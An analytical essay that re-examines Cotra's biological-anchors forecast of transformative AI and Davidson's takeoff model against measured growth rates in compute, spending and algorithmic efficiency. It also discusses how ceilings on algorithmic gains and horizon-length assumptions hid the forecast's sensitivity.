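By 2100, hardware matters far more than algorithms or spending, because it keeps improving for decades after the other two reach their limits. For 2036, the three trends matter about equally. Nostalgebraist's choice of 2100 therefore showed hardware at its most important, though freezing hardware progress would also have ruled out a median anywhere near 2052.

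Alexander replied in the 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten that he had never entirely understood the objection. He argued that Cotra's forecast assumes Moore's Law will last long enough, just as it assumes no meteor will hit the Earth first, and that it is still useful for calculating a date given those assumptions. He added that AI seems on track to arrive before Moore's Law ends.

The meteor comparison is unfair to nostalgebraist, since a hardware slowdown before 2100 is far more likely than a catastrophic impact. But the reply is sound for early dates, because on Cotra's inputs, transformative AI in the mid-2030s requires about two orders of magnitude of hardware improvement, not seven.

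Alexander also thought nostalgebraist was right in spirit, because a complicated model can hinge on one or two inputs. Nostalgebraist had mentioned another candidate almost in passing: the 34% depended on Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which she had researched very little. (It also depended on growth in spending.)

### Davidson's model and the measured growth rates

The evidence about algorithmic progress came through a successor to Cotra's model, Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Like hers, it compares the computation AI needs with the computation somebody can afford. It measures both in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic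 value. As AI systems cross that gap, they do more of the work of improving chips and algorithms, which accelerates progress.

Alexander's summary of the model, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, gives about three years for AI to go from automating 20% of jobs to automating all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Adding the feedback from automation to AI progress moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

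In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Alexander applied the results to Cotra as well. He reports that she and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. The difference compounds to a factor of more than 200 in five years.

Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. Effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year, and dividing that by 1.3 leaves 2.8-fold for physical computation. Measured growth in physical computation was, by coincidence, also 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the total error. Part of the rest came from developers training for longer, which neither forecast included.

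The expected 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute does not match any single period in Cotra's spreadsheet, but it is close to the average from 2020 to 2030. Until 2025, spending doubles about every six months, and effective compute grows roughly sixfold to sevenfold a year. After 2025, effective compute grows 2.3-fold to 2.6-fold a year, depending on the anchor. If the cost of the largest training run rises from $3 million in 2020 to $6 billion in 2030, spending grows 2.1-fold a year on average, and multiplying by 1.32 for hardware and 1.3 for algorithms gives about 3.7. The 3.6 may have been calculated this way.

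A LessWrong post, *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), appears to be Crox's report card, although its totals differ slightly. It gives a measured growth rate of 12-fold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold originally assumed in Davidson's interactive model. The 2.5-fold rate is close to Cotra's rate after 2025. The table compares the post's figures from Epoch with the rates in Cotra's best-guess sheet.

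| Yearly growth | Cotra, to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch, as of early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.5- to 2.6-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Physical training compute | 5-fold | 1.9-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 3-fold |

Cotra's hardware rate was near the bottom of the measured range. Her spending forecast rose faster than actual spending before 2025 and then slowed too soon. She forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, but a comment under the post cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in total in 2024, so a single run took a much smaller share of the budget than she had assumed. According to the post, physical training compute would keep growing at the measured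 pace only until about 2030, after which each new generation would cost a developer hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How the recalculated date became 2030

According to Alexander, putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* shows that the growth rates alone do not move the date that far.

| Change to Davidson's model | AI can automate the whole economy |
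|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The post's scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. The second change cuts the effective compute needed for full automation by nearly four orders of magnitude, from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32. It rests on a judgment that AI systems in late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The post puts those systems at about 1e27 effective FLOP and assumes that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes a millionfold increase in effective compute.

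The 2.5% is hard to establish. The post cites a METR test in which AI systems matched human researchers when both had about four hours. It also cites interviews in which researchers expected early automation to come mainly from software engineering. But it says the true share could be 0.25% or 15%, either of which would shift the date substantially. On these figures, the compute requirement, which is the hardest input to measure, moves the date by eight years, while the measured growth rates move it by five to six.

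### The ImageNet study behind the low rate

Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt leading models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one only until it matched AlexNet. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower improvement of between 1.2- and 1.4-fold a year.

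Cotra knew of one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, a 2013 study of six fields by Katja Grace. She did not examine it in detail, because it mostly predated the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into the units she needed. Paul Christiano, who knew the study, thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose a slower rate partly because TAI might need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control.

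In the passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra first warns, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She expected many readers to change her assumptions and said that some would find it more reasonable to shorten the halving times. Her own adjustment explains about a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold on a logarithmic scale. The study's rate, which was already too slow, explains the rest.

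Alexander attributes the slow rate to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, unlike training the most capable AI systems. Later research found that algorithmic progress appears roughly ten times slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones.

### What a faster rate does with and without the ceilings

Correcting algorithmic progress in the spreadsheet brings Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations only if the user also changes the ceilings, contrary to Alexander's argument that the correction alone would have been enough. The table below uses simplified arithmetic with hard limits and Cotra's original prices and spending. Its last two columns cover all the anchors and use the bell-curve approximation.

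| Algorithmic progress | Ceilings | Medium-horizon median affordable | Median, all anchors | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | Kept | late 2043 | 2047 | 9% |
| Threefold a year | Kept | late 2043 | 2047 | 15% |
| Cotra's rates | Removed | late 2041 | 2045 | 9% |
| Threefold a year | Removed | 2032 | 2033 | 31% |

If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its 1,000-fold limit on reductions in a little over six years, by the spring of 2026. The requirement then stays at 3e31 FLOP, and growth in spending and hardware again doesn't meet it until late 2043. Without the limit, the requirement falls to about 6e28 FLOP by the start of 2032. Supply is then about 3e28 FLOP and overtakes the requirement within months. Cotra's later price correction would move the date a little over a year earlier, to about 2031.

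A partial change to the ceiling has an intermediate effect. At threefold a year, a 10,000-fold ceiling gives 2039 for the medium-horizon anchor, and a 100,000-fold ceiling gives 2035.

Neither change does much alone, but together they move the overall median by about 14 years. Alexander correctly identified the most mistaken growth rate, but entering the true rate alone in the 2020 spreadsheet would still have given a median near 2050.

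The measured rate is also evidence against the ceilings. If algorithms for TAI have improved threefold a year since 2020, the total gain passed 100-fold in 2024 and 1,000-fold in 2026, more than Cotra allowed for the short- and medium-horizon anchors. But researchers measure these gains on existing models and tasks, and only some of the gains may carry over to a transformative model. *Takeoff speeds update* also warns that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical computation and might not act as a simple multiplier. A forecaster could reasonably raise the ceilings 100-fold and still keep them.

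### Task length and effective horizon length

Alexander also used new evidence to judge Cotra's horizon anchors, but he seems to have confused two quantities. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In February 2026 Alexander wrote that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take several hours, and would soon be able to do tasks that take a day. By November 2026 METR was reporting task lengths of up to 27 hours. He concluded that the anchor based on seconds was ruled out.

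Cotra's effective horizon length concerns feedback during training, whereas METR's task length is based on how long a person would take to do the tasks a finished model can complete. A model that gets feedback on every word it predicts would have an effective horizon of about a second, even if its METR task length were a day.

METR's task length is different from Cotra's horizon length, because METR tests finished models and does not measure how often they got feedback in training. A six-hour task length therefore doesn't show that a model has a horizon of 21,600 seconds, which by Cotra's formula would require 21,600 times as much training computation as a one-second horizon for a model of the same size. If anything, METR's results support the short-horizon anchor, because models that learned mostly from short-horizon data completed long tasks. Developers now also train models with reinforcement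 learning on longer tasks, so the average horizon has probably risen, but estimating how far requires knowing the mix of training data.

The same confusion applies to a guess by the AI Futures team, the group behind *AI 2027*. The team thought AI would need a time horizon between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Alexander took this to mean that all three of Cotra's horizon anchors were off by at least an order of magnitude. He supported the upper limit by noting that people who stay at an AI company for less than a year still do valuable work there. Both points concern what AI must be able to do, and showing how a developer must train it requires a further argument.

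Alexander thought the horizons hardly mattered because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. This is roughly true of Cotra's mixture, since putting all the weight on the medium-horizon anchor gives late 2043, about three years before the approximation's median for the full set. But it would not be true for a reader who favoured the short or long horizon, because the medians for those two become affordable about 27 years apart.

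### Why adjustable files did not expose the problem

Cotra let readers test every input and told them which one she had studied least. Alexander says she did a sensitivity analysis, at least in spirit, but that it still gave TAI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as people now expect. Hobbhahn had already entered a faster rate of algorithmic progress into the model in 2022.

Alexander had tried the spreadsheet himself that year. In his earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, he made these changes together:

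- equal weights of 20% for every anchor except the genome anchor, which got none
- a spending cap of 0.1% of GDP instead of 1%, with GDP growing at 2% a year instead of 3%
- FLOP per dollar doubling every 3.5 years instead of 2.5
- an algorithmic halving time of 1.5 years, close to the rate in the ImageNet study

The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he remarked that the changes "don't really do much". The faster algorithmic rate cannot have had much effect, because even at Cotra's slower rates every anchor reaches its ceiling by about 2053, so the requirements in 2065 are the same either way. His test therefore could not have detected the importance of the algorithmic rate, even though it is the decisive input.

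Other readers could easily have been falsely reassured in the same way. In Yudkowsky's critique, as Alexander summarises it, an imagined spokesman for Open Philanthropy defends the report by saying that the model is not very sensitive to algorithmic progress. That was true of the median with the ceilings in place. Somebody who changed one cell at a time would have confirmed it, because a large effect appears only when the rate and the ceilings change together.

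A commenter on Alexander's 2026 review suggested that social pressure might have settled the date in advance, though the commenter did not accuse Cotra of deliberate deception. In that case, if she had used the right algorithmic rate, she would have adjusted something else until the result looked reasonable again. As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra's August 2022 update gave several reasons for shorter timelines, none of which was simply a faster algorithmic rate, so a reasonable version of the model could have produced earlier dates in other ways.

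Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom to choose a different rate, because the ImageNet study was the only one she could have used. He said that even if she had adjusted the rate upward, the forecast would still have been far too late. This is a fair defence of the rate, except that she also had the Grace study, which she set aside. It is a weaker defence of the ceilings, which came from her own judgment about how much waste better algorithms could remove.
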